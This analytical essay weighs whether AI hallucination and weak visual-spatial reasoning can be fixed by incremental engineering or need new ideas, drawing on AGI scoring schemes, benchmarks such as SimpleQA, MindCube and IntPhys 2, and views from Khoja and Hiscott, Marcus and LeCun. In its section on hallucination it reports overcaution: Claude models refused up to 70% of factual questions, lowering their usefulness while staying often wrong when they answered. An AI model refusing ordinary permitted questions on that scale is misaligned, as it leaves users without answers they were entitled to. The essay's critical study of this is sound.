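# Hallucination and visual-spatial reasoning in AI models: incremental engineering or conceptual breakthrough?

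## The question and how the two gaps are measured

Large language models are AI systems trained on huge collections of text to continue a piece of writing, and many now accept images too. The best outdo most people at mathematics, but two weaknesses persist. One is hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. The other is visual and spatial reasoning, which means working out positions, shapes, rotations, routes and viewpoints, including ones that a picture does not directly show.

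In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes only visual questions that three people independently answered correctly. In one question, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to name an animal hidden in a field of zigzag stripes. The animal was a panda, but in three attempts the model answered cat, cat and tiger. For another picture, it had to count the rings with exactly the same colour as a marked one. It answered 56, 78 and 121, but the correct number is 106.

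Researchers disagree about what it would take to close these two gaps. Some expect incremental engineering to be enough, meaning more data, more computing power and known training methods. Others think the field needs a conceptual breakthrough, either a new architecture or a new kind of learning. This matters for forecasting because past rates of improvement are some guide to the future if engineering is enough, but not to when a breakthrough will happen.

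### Where the question comes from

The debate took its present form in October 2025, when *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to score how close a model comes to artificial general intelligence. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth ten points.

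| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hallucination accounts for four points of the memory retrieval score, and both models got none of them. The four memory retrieval points they did earn came from fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil. Visual reasoning accounts for two of the ten visual processing points, and GPT-5 got neither. It earned its visual points by recognising and generating images.

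A model that scores zero here may still have some of the ability. The visual reasoning points require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers), which cover general spatial skills, mental rotation and folding, charts, physical scenes and clock faces. The hallucination points require a rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, without internet access, so a model could halve its hallucinations and still score zero.

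The total hides even more because it is a plain average, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out. The two sub-scores make up six of its hundred points, so a model could fail both completely and still reach 94%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

### How a model answers, and how it takes in a picture

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens across a very large body of text, and each error shifts the parameters a little. In post-training,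 developers adjust the model using worked examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a program can check. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which computes each token's representation using those of other tokens.

When asked for a birthday, the model produces whatever date its parameters make likely, rather than looking it up in a table. Even if the training text contained too little to determine the correct date, the most likely continuation may still be a date.

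A vision-language model places a vision encoder, a second neural network, in front of a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A 448-by-448-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 1,024 patches. A connecting layer then converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for text, often merging some of them. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model alongside the words of the question.

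Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, point out that the model therefore encodes the image once, as a fixed sequence, and has no explicit loop for looking again, whereas a person's eyes keep returning to a picture as ideas about it form. The model may still shift its attention among the visual tokens while it reasons, so the design alone does not prove that it will fail. Their test requires following ropes through tangles or comparing shapes across an image. The best model solved 10.6% of the items without tools.

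### Three sizes of advance, and a test to tell them apart

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which treats both gaps as engineering problems, sorts advances in AI into three sizes. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering is incremental. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. A paradigm shift remakes the field, as the pretrained transformer did. In this debate, a conceptual breakthrough means either of the larger two.

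The yardsticks are vivid but hard to apply to cases in between. Larger training runs are easy to classify as engineering, because they use the same network and the same prediction task with more text and more chips. Training on human feedback is harder to classify. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. This gives the same network a new objective. It looked like a real advance when developers first applied it to general-purpose assistants, and it is now routine.

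Reasoning models raise the same difficulty, although the essay uses them as its yardstick. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to a correct result, so that they write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Transformers, reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers all existed before 2024, so one could reasonably call the combination good engineering. Much of the work of adding a vision encoder consisted of joining two kinds of network that researchers already had, even though it seems like the largest of the four steps because it changes the architecture itself.

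People usually call a method incremental engineering or a conceptual breakthrough after they know how well it worked. Nearly every successful fix recombines known parts and adds something new, so optimists can cite the known parts to support their view and sceptics can cite the new ones.

A narrower, more useful test is whether the gap closed with the same architecture and training objective, given more or better data and compute. Larger training runs pass. Human feedback and reasoning models fail because they changed the objective, and the vision encoder fails because it changed the architecture. The test also needs a starting date, since methods that were new in 2022 or 2024 are now standard. October 2025 is the natural choice. All four methods were in use by then, so closing a gap by doing more of them counts as incremental engineering.

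A "yes" on this test settles the matter in favour of engineering, but a "no" does not establish a conceptual breakthrough, because a change of architecture can be trivial. After a "no", one still has to ask how much had to change. The test also depends on a published recipe, and the leading companies don't publish most of theirs, so it works better on open experiments than on commercial models.

The result of such an experiment can also depend on how broadly the gap is defined. *JigShape* (2026) compares vision-language models on jigsaw puzzles. Without further training, most of them placed the pieces of a four-by-four puzzle little better than at random. Models trained further on solved examples placed more than 97% of the pieces correctly, but their performance fell steeply on larger grids. Better data therefore closed the gap on four-by-four jigsaws but not on jigsaws in general, so anyone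 who applies the test has to say which gap they mean before looking at the result.

### Hallucinations, mistakes and lies

A hallucination differs from a lie, which is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The model gave three different birthdays in three attempts, which suggests that it had no settled date to conceal.

The line between hallucination and faulty reasoning is harder to draw. Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other models went as high as 7. The models could have found the correct answer, 1, by counting the letters in the question. But careful thought can't produce an obscure birthday, so there a model should abstain by saying "I don't know". It helps to call an error a hallucination, in the narrow sense, when abstaining would have been the best available answer. Kalai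 and colleagues use the word more widely and count the letter error as an "intrinsic" hallucination, one that contradicts the user's prompt. But the narrow sense fits the tests at the centre of this debate, SimpleQA above all, because they require models to recall facts.

Some visual errors closely resemble hallucination. One item in *HumanSightBench* shows a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four models, with three attempts each, all read "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, which one would expect in such a bubble. Su and colleagues chose cases like this as illustrations, so the cases do not establish whether a pull towards the likely answer causes both gaps, or how often it does so.

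"Hallucination rate" can mean two things. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer 10. The first measure is the share of all questions it got wrong, which is 30%. The second counts only the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part, which is 75%. The second is more informative because it isolates the model's tendency to guess, whereas the first also falls when the model learns more facts. Calibration is a related measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

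### What a score has to beat

A percentage means little without two reference points. The lower one is the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. It is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero when the model must supply a number. In a four-by-four jigsaw, each piece has 16 possible places, so random placement gets 6.25% of the pieces right on average. Among the models tested in *JigShape* without special training, GPT-5.5 placed 69.65% of the pieces correctly, while the others placed between 6.62% and 11.97%, only slightly better than chance.

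The upper reference point is the human baseline, the score of people who took the same test, which depends on who they were and how many took it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 adults for *BabyVision*, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who averaged 94.1% on 388 visual questions. Their comparison with children used only 20 questions, answered in one class period by 20 children in each of four age groups, all from a single school population. The baseline of 96.1% in Zhang and colleagues' test comes from three people, which is enough to show that a gap exists when the model scores 10.6% but would be far too few if it scored 90%.

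*HumanSightBench* has no human average because it includes only questions that all three annotators answered correctly. The researchers then removed questions that models had already mastered, so Astra's 65.6% on the rest doesn't estimate how often it misreads everyday pictures. The score is pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any one of three attempts is right. The average accuracy of a single attempt could therefore be anywhere from 21.9%, if every solved question was answered correctly only once, to 65.6%. Chen and colleagues instead average over three runs, so percentages from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

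### Which human, and with what tools

Two ambiguities run through the whole debate, and people who seem to disagree about the evidence have sometimes just resolved them differently.

"Human-level" can mean an average adult or an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a well-educated adult, but they explain that a full score describes someone "highly proficient" in every tested dimension, which is more than a college degree implies. Their thresholds also vary by test. Full marks on Raven's matrices, which involve completing visual patterns, require a score at the 90th human percentile, while some other tests require only the typical human score. A rival scheme, Levels of AGI, grades systems by human percentiles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, notes that Levels of AGI leaves open which percentile belongs to which level.

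For simple visual puzzles, it makes little difference whether models are compared with ordinary adults or experts, because ordinary adults already score near the top. The choice matters more for hallucination. On obscure factual questions, a model may well know more than the average adult, and people's advantage, if they have one, is that they admit when they don't know. Comparing the model with an expert who knows the answers would test knowledge instead.

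The second ambiguity is whether a fix made with outside tools counts. A model that can search the web will get many birthdays right. Hendrycks and colleagues switch search off when they test for hallucination, and they call reliance on it a "capability contortion", a strength in one area that covers for a weakness in another. In their view, search hides two defects: the model cannot reliably recall the knowledge already in its parameters, and it has no lasting memory that it can update from experience. One could object that people look things up too, and that a user who wants a correct date does not care where it came from. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different questions, since search can close the gap in the product without improving the model's own recall. Under the test proposed above, adding search counts as incremental engineering because it can leave the architecture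 and the objective unchanged.

For vision, the choice changes the scores a lot. When Zhang and colleagues let coding agents write and run their own image-analysis programs, accuracy rose to between 24.7% and 50.6%, depending on the agent, which is still far below the accuracy of the three human participants. The programs were unreliable on realistic images, and the agents often missed the failures because catching them requires the same close visual inspection that the models do poorly.

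## The case that incremental engineering is enough

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott estimate how big an advance is needed in each ability on which GPT-5 lost points. They expect incremental engineering to be enough for hallucination, visual reasoning, physical intuition and spatial memory. They published soon after Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that AGI was about a decade away, and they think it could arrive much sooner. Khoja is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Hendrycks gave substantial input on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*.

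The exception is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can't retain anything new once a conversation is over. Long inputs can substitute for memory for a while, but not for weeks or months. One test Hendrycks and colleagues propose is to show a model a 3,000-word story and ask about the plot in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift, since the leading companies are already working on it and have some idea of how to proceed.

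The table shows how much each of these abilities contributes to the hundred-point AGI score.

| Ability | Points at stake | Pass mark | Advance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 4 | Under 5% on SimpleQA | Incremental |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Over 80% on SPACE and four other tests | Incremental |
| Physical intuition | 2 | Over 85% on IntPhys 2 | Incremental |
| Spatial memory | 1 | Over 90% on MindCube-Tiny and over 80% on VSI-Bench | Incremental |
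| Continual learning | 10 | Recall in a new session after a delay | Standard breakthrough |

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPACE, a benchmark adapted from classic psychological tests of spatial ability. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, which tests whether a model can use a few photographs of a scene to answer questions about objects that are out of view. MindCube-Tiny is a sample of 1,050 of its questions. VSI-Bench tests spatial memory of places seen on video, and IntPhys 2 tests whether a model can tell if an event on video is physically possible.

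Khoja and Hiscott rely on four inferences, which differ a good deal in strength.

### Recent gains will continue

On a subset of SPACE, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. The gap with human performance shrank by about 60% in 15 months. On MindCube, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Based on the SPACE scores, Khoja and Hiscott expect rapid progress from business-as-usual development.

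Of these figures, Khoja and Hendrycks describe only the 70.8% as an internal result. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where they work. The subset is probably the eight multiple-choice tasks in which people look at pictures of objects or small layouts, because the human scores that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for those tasks average 88.9%. Examples include recognising a rotated shape and remembering the order in which blocks lit up. If so, the subset leaves out the five tasks about finding one's way through an environment, on which GPT-4o was near chance when it saw the route from a walker's viewpoint. The rise from 43.8% to 70.8% would then not reflect any improvement in navigation.

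A bigger problem with treating these gains as a trend is that it assumes the next gain will come from the same methods as the last. The earlier score is from GPT-4o, which answers directly, and the later one is from GPT-5, which is a reasoning model. Khoja and Hiscott use the arrival of reasoning models as their yardstick for a standard breakthrough. Some of the 27-point gain on SPACE may therefore have come from a breakthrough, and we can't tell how much from two scores.

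Proponents of incremental engineering could fairly reply that improving reasoning models further now counts as engineering. But a new method may well bring its largest gains early. If it does, a forecast based on a period that included a breakthrough will overestimate progress in a period without one.

Averages can also make progress look more even than it is. Wang and colleagues report only 47.59% for GPT-5 on MindCube and divide the questions into three kinds:

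| Kind of question | What the photographs show | GPT-5 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Views from one spot as the camera turns | 93.33% | 36.36% |
| Around | Objects from different sides, some hiding others | 41.63% | 30.66% |
| Among | A central object, with a different neighbour behind it in each view | 34.17% | 32.29% |

GPT-5 had nearly mastered one kind of question and was barely better than guessing on another, so its overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Rotation questions make up 5% of the full benchmark but 19% of MindCube-Tiny. Weighting the three scores by the full benchmark's mix gives about 38%, while weighting them by MindCube-Tiny's gives about 47%. A rise in the average could therefore mean that models have solved one kind of problem and made almost no progress on the rest. In that case, the rise would be a poor reason to expect equally fast progress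 on the rest.

A model's benchmark score can also rise without an improvement in the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on data very similar to the test questions, and recommend checking models on rephrased or new ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes rapid gains on benchmarks in 2025 and growing doubts about how reliable those benchmarks are.

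### If one developer can do it, so can the others

GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, and Khoja and Hiscott describe them as close to human levels, but not yet there. They conclude that incremental engineering can solve the problem. They reason similarly about audio, where Sesame AI, a startup that makes voice companions, had better voice models than the largest companies. That suggests the large companies were giving audio a low priority and could catch up with known techniques.

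This is a better argument than extrapolation because it relies on something that already exists. But it works only if the successful model has solved the problem rather than exchanged it for another one. A model can get fewer SimpleQA questions wrong either by knowing more of the answers or by abstaining more often.

The available evidence suggests that the Claude models' low error rate comes mostly from abstention. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused so many factual questions that it limited their usefulness, and that their accuracy was still low when they answered. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more. The news site iAfrica put the refusal rate of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at up to 70%. OpenAI is a competitor with some interest in this result, and the models could not browse the web, which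 most users would allow. Still, if a model refuses often and is frequently wrong when it answers, superior knowledge can't be the main reason for its low error rate.

Suppose a model refuses 70 out of 100 questions, answers 15 correctly and gets 15 wrong. It hallucinates on 15% of the questions, about half GPT-5's rate, but half of the answers it gives are false. A model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so it would pass the 5% test and get all four points.

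Abstention is still legitimate, and Khoja and Hiscott themselves say that a model should often decline to answer. Its value depends on which questions the model declines. Refusing at random removes correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones, whereas a model that can identify its doubtful answers can avoid most of its errors and keep most of its correct answers. The low accuracy that OpenAI found suggests that the Claude models of mid-2025 were not very good at identifying doubtful answers.

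So the comparison supports a narrower claim than Khoja and Hiscott make. Developers already knew how to build a more cautious model, and more caution may be enough to reach the 5% mark. The comparison does not show that they knew how to reach it while keeping the model useful.

### The fault lies in perception

Models also do worse than most people on the visual patterns of Raven's matrices. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when they get the same puzzles as text descriptions. Enlarging a grid puzzle without changing its logic also hurts models' performance. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models reason well enough but have trouble with visual perception, which engineering could plausibly improve.

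The comparison isolates perception only if the text and the picture pose the same problem. Often they don't, because whoever writes the description has already picked out the relevant objects and features. Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who made text versions of nearly all their tasks, warn that some of these versions are "substantially easier" than the images. Their mental rotation pictures show three-dimensional shapes, while the text version uses flat grids of characters and allows only certain rotations. People also did better on the text version, scoring 90.0% against 78.5% on the pictures, and poor eyesight can hardly explain that difference.

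GPT-4o scored 33.3% on the pictures and only 41.9% on the easier text version. Its errors on the text version can't have come from failing to see a picture. GPT-4o is an old model, and a reasoning model might do much better, so this result doesn't refute the diagnosis for GPT-5. But it shows that a gap between text and image scores can have two causes at once.

Even if perception is at fault, it remains unclear how much work it will take to fix. If the vision encoder has simply seen too few diagrams, more data may be enough. If encoding the image only once loses something the model needs later, developers may have to change the architecture. Khoja and Hiscott say only that engineering "could" deliver the improvement, and the text experiments can't show which explanation is right.

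### General progress lifts weak areas too

For physical intuition, Khoja and Hiscott have no rapid gains to cite, since the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2. They argue that general progress is "a tide that lifts many boats" and say they would not be surprised by significant improvements from ordinary engineering. This prediction is cautious, because a model could improve significantly from near chance and still score far below the 85% pass mark.

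Some evidence supports the idea that abilities rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found strong correlations between the computing power used in pretraining and a variety of capabilities. Scores near chance can also improve quickly. On MindCube's rotation questions, guessing would get about 36%. None of the ten open models that Wang and colleagues tested got more than 39%, but GPT-5 got 93%.

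By October 2025, the total AGI score had more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, yet even the best models could barely tell possible events from impossible ones. If such general progress improves physical intuition, we would expect to have seen a larger effect by then. Perhaps the effect appears only after models cross some threshold, but a near-chance score is equally compatible with no effect.

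Khoja and Hiscott also exempt continual learning from the general rise, reasonably, because fixed parameters stand in its way. But then we have to ask whether something specific is blocking each of the other abilities too. They mention that Yann LeCun and others think physical understanding may need more fundamental advances, but give no separate reason to think it doesn't. This inference has the least support of the four.

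### Optimism about continual learning, and an experiment on spatial memory

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about continual learning. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he said that models already learn from what they read within a single conversation, so developers might train them to get better at that, or even update their parameters as the conversation goes on. He described such ideas as "very close to the ideas we have now", but he said only that they "could perhaps" work, and he runs a company that sells these models. If he is right, continual learning, the one breakthrough on Khoja and Hiscott's list, may turn out to be an extension of existing methods.

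Wang and colleagues don't claim that engineering will close every gap, but their experiments on spatial memory are the most direct evidence for the view so far. They took Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small open vision-language model, which answered 37.8% of MindCube-Tiny correctly. They first tried to help it without any training:

- Adding an intermediate view between the photographs made almost no difference (37.9%).
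- Asking the model to reason in words before answering raised its score to 40.5%.
- Replacing the photographs with a correct map of the scene, showing the objects and camera positions, lowered it to 32.0%. When the model also reasoned in words about the map, it reached 41.4%.

The map result counts against the idea that perception is the main problem. The map gave the model the layout it would otherwise have had to work out from the photographs, and the model still couldn't use it well. But a three-billion-parameter model may be worse at reasoning than GPT-5, so the result may not apply to larger models.

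Training helped far more. Wang and colleagues prepared 10,000 examples with maps and written reasoning, and trained the model to draw a map of the scene and then reason from it. Its score rose to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.3%. This counts as incremental engineering because the architecture stayed the same and the training methods were already standard. The small model also beat GPT-5, which scored 47.59% in the same paper. Its advantage can't have come from size, which suggests that larger models did badly on MindCube partly because nobody had trained them for this kind of problem.

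It is less clear how far the result extends. People score about 95% on a diagnostic subset of MindCube, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, so the trained model had closed less than half the gap to human performance. A program generates the test questions from templates, and the model had practised on questions of the same kind. The jigsaw experiments in *JigShape* are a reason for caution, since models that had mastered four-by-four puzzles did much worse on larger ones. To show that targeted training had improved spatial memory in general, researchers would need to find that the MindCube model also did better on a test it hadn't trained for.

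### The forecast

Khoja personally gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the Substack copy of his essay with Hiscott, he writes that the latest models have made him more confident in this forecast, but he did not change the dates or probabilities.

The forecast depends more on continual learning than on hallucination or vision. Continual learning is worth ten points, so a model that lacked it completely could score at most 90%, which is below the threshold. Khoja's dates therefore require a breakthrough by his own account. The four gaps that he and Hiscott leave to engineering are worth nine points in total, and a model could miss up to four of those points and still pass if it did everything else perfectly.

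## The case that new ideas are needed

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published *Future of AI Research*, a report by a panel of 24 researchers. AAAI (2025) also surveyed 475 people for the report, two thirds of them in academia and about a fifth of them students. In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder used this result for its headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

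People with very different views could have answered "unlikely". Scaling up usually means adding computing power and data, so the answer fits both someone who expects targeted training to be enough and Khoja and Hiscott, who think continual learning needs a breakthrough. The question was also about AGI as a whole, so the answers don't show which missing ability the respondents had in mind.

The survey's questions on factuality, which the report defines as refraining from false statements, are more relevant to this debate. About 60% of those who answered disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Of six ways to improve factuality, new neural network architectures rated highest, with 73% calling research on them important or very important, followed by external fact-checking tools at 70%. The report doesn't print the full questions, so we don't know what respondents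 took "soon" to mean. Calling research on architectures important is also a weaker claim than saying that nothing else will work, and many of the same people must have backed fact-checking tools. Henry Kautz, who chaired the factuality chapter, expects improvement from teams of AI agents that check each other's facts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Like web search, that would count as incremental engineering.

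The survey shows that doubts about pure scaling were common in early 2025, but "new ideas" can mean anything from better picture captions to a replacement for the language model.

### New recipes for vision

In *Scaling and Beyond*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call for relatively little change. They argue that simply making today's vision-language models larger will not produce spatial reasoning, and they look for why models struggle with it at each stage of building one.

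The first is the training data. Models learn to connect pictures with words from large collections of captioned images, and few captions mention where things are. In LAION-2B, a collection of 5.9 billion samples, common spatial prepositions appeared at a rate of 0.22% after uses such as "under $25" were filtered out. The rate was 64.71% in ShareGPT4V-PT, a much smaller set with detailed captions, but captions of that quality are expensive. Descriptions of movement, rotation or a change of viewpoint are rarer still. A model can therefore learn what a cup looks like from millions of pictures but get very little practice at describing where the cup is relative to other objects.

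The second is the architecture. Many models arrange the visual tokens in a single line, row after row, before passing them to the language model. In an image of 32 by 32 patches, a patch is one place away from its neighbour on the right but 32 places away from the patch directly below it. Language models also usually let each token use information only from earlier ones. This suits text, which people read in order, but it prevents a patch at the top of an image from using information from one at the bottom. Some connecting layers also merge or mix the patches, which can blur their positions.

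The third is the training objective. Most vision-language models learn only from errors in the text they produce, so training doesn't directly correct a model that misjudges a layout but still produces the right words. *Scaling and Beyond* cites an experiment in which models did better when training also corrected the pictures they generated as steps in their reasoning.

These are plausible causes, but the paper offers little evidence of how much each one matters. Its case study tested two open models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, on mazes, and neither planned a correct path. Qwen2-VL's answers were more reasonable, and the paper suggests this may be because that model gives each image patch separate position numbers for height and width. But the two models differ in many other ways, so controlled studies of encoders are a better way to tell such causes apart.

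The proposals are also less radical than the paper's language. Richer captions are better data, and Qwen2-VL already had the improved position numbers when the paper came out. Changes to the training objective would not count as incremental engineering under the narrow test, but they could still be small. Khoja and Hiscott never said that scale alone would be enough for vision, so they could accept most of this list. Both sides can cite the MindCube experiment as support. Training the small model took a dedicated effort, as *Scaling and Beyond* would predict, but it did not take a new architecture.

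In June 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee ran his own image tests on the leading models and described the results in Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, but Google's Gemini models did not. Lee still judged the two best models' geometric reasoning to be about as good as young children's. He concluded that "more fundamental architectural innovations may be needed" for superhuman performance.

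Lee argues that if data and computing power produced truly general intelligence, a model's abilities should improve together, yet over the same period models improved dramatically at mathematics and coding but only a little at understanding images. This is a fair objection to the idea that general progress will improve every weak area. It is weaker as an argument about architecture, because developers may have put more work into code, which brings in money and can be checked automatically. The difference between the companies also suggests that known methods could still produce gains, unless Google's models have an architectural weakness that the others lack. Lee's conclusion also concerns superhuman performance, a much higher standard than matching an ordinary adult.

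### Hallucination as a fault of memory

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, traces hallucination to the way neural networks store facts. A database keeps a separate record for each person, so a program can detect an empty birthday field. A language model instead spreads what it has learned about millions of people across the same parameters, so facts about similar people can blend together and nothing marks a fact as missing. AAAI similarly says that language models rebuild memories from distributed bits of information instead of retrieving them from a fixed store. On this account, DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai because it reconstructed the date each time.

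Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit records and rules that a program can inspect. Of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

The storage argument explains why blending happens, but it doesn't show that a neural network can't learn to notice it. Many psychologists think human memory is reconstructive too, yet people can often tell when they don't know a birthday. The low accuracy of the cautious Claude models of mid-2025 gave little encouragement that models can learn to detect their own gaps. But those results cover only particular models, and Marcus's argument depends on the stronger claim that the architecture can't do much better.

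It is also unclear how new a hybrid would have to be. A language model that looks up a birthday in a database before answering already combines a neural network with explicit records. AAAI notes that Amazon's cloud service supports "automated reasoning checks", which compare a model's output with a set of rules and discard answers that break them. If such combinations are enough, Marcus and the optimists may both be right, he about the cause of hallucination and they about the work needed to reduce it. The two views conflict only if the model must be reliable without external records or checks, or if the symbolic part must be built into the network.

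### World models learned from video

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts how a physical scene will change. In *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), he proposed a design based on the observation that people and animals learn a great deal about the world just by watching it.

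Text is a poor substitute for observing the physical world because writers leave out what everyone knows. Few people write that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. Video contains plenty of this information, but the method that works for text is hard to apply to it. A language model can represent several possible continuations at once by assigning a probability to each possible next token, but a video has far too many possible next frames to list in the same way.

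One could train a network to predict the pixels of a future video frame directly and penalise it for the squared difference between its prediction and the real frame. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest average error blends the two futures and shows a faint ball on each side, which never happens in reality. Newer video generators avoid this by producing one possible future at a time. They still have to get every visible detail right, including the flicker of background leaves, which matters very little for understanding where the ball will go.

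LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a description of the missing part instead of the part itself. In V-JEPA, the version for video that Meta built, training works as follows:

1. The software hides part of a video. Call the visible part *x* and the hidden part *y*.
2. One encoder turns *x* into a set of vectors, and a second encoder turns *y* into another set.
3. A third network, the predictor, takes the vectors for *x* and estimates the vectors for *y*.
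4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimated vectors and the actual ones.

The system never draws the hidden part. Because the encoders are learned, they can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of the leaves, and keep the position of the ball.

With this freedom, both encoders could produce the same vector for every video, making every prediction perfect without the system learning anything. V-JEPA guards against this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first instead of training it directly on the prediction error.

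JEPA is only one part of LeCun's proposal. In slides from July, LeCun (2023) places the world model inside a larger system, with separate modules for perception and for configuring the other modules to suit a task. To plan, the system would predict the results of different sequences of actions and search for one that best meets its objective, whereas a language model picks one token at a time.

If the whole design proved necessary, that would be a paradigm shift. JEPA alone is a smaller step, because V-JEPA uses transformers and mainly changes what they learn to predict. LeCun's argument also applies more directly to vision than to hallucination. Watching video might teach a model that objects still exist when hidden behind a screen, but it won't teach it Adam Kalai's birthday. If asked for the birthday, the model would still need some way to detect that it lacks the answer.

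Advocates of embodied AI ask for even more. The AAAI chapter on the subject argues that an agent which only watches video can't learn how to act, and that agents which interact with the world can test their beliefs about cause and effect, but it doesn't call embodiment strictly necessary for learning causal models. In the survey, 75% of those who answered the part on embodiment agreed that it is important for the future of AI research, but only 31% of all respondents answered that part, probably those most interested in robots.

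### Physical intuition as a test

If LeCun is right, a system trained to predict video in JEPA's way should understand simple physics better than a language model does. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) provide a demanding test of this in *IntPhys 2*. They work at Meta, which developed V-JEPA, so they had little reason to make the model look bad.

The benchmark borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. It contains 1,416 computer-generated videos and covers four principles:

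- Permanence: an object continues to exist when it is out of sight.
- Immutability: an object keeps its shape and structure.
- Continuity: an object moves smoothly through space and time.
- Solidity: an object can't pass through another.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick obstacle is in the way, the ball should change course, and a video in which it rolls straight on is impossible. Without the obstacle, the reverse is true. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong. In every scene, an object or a turn of the camera hides the crucial moment, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

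Three people watched each video, and the majority verdict was right 96.44% of the time on the main set. One person alone would probably score a little lower. On the held-out set, whose answers Meta keeps private, people scored 92.44%. The table compares this with the models' scores and also shows their results on IntPhys, an older and simpler benchmark. Guessing would score 50%.

| System | What it does | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
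|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicts vectors | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicts vectors | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | Generates video | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Fills in hidden pixels | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
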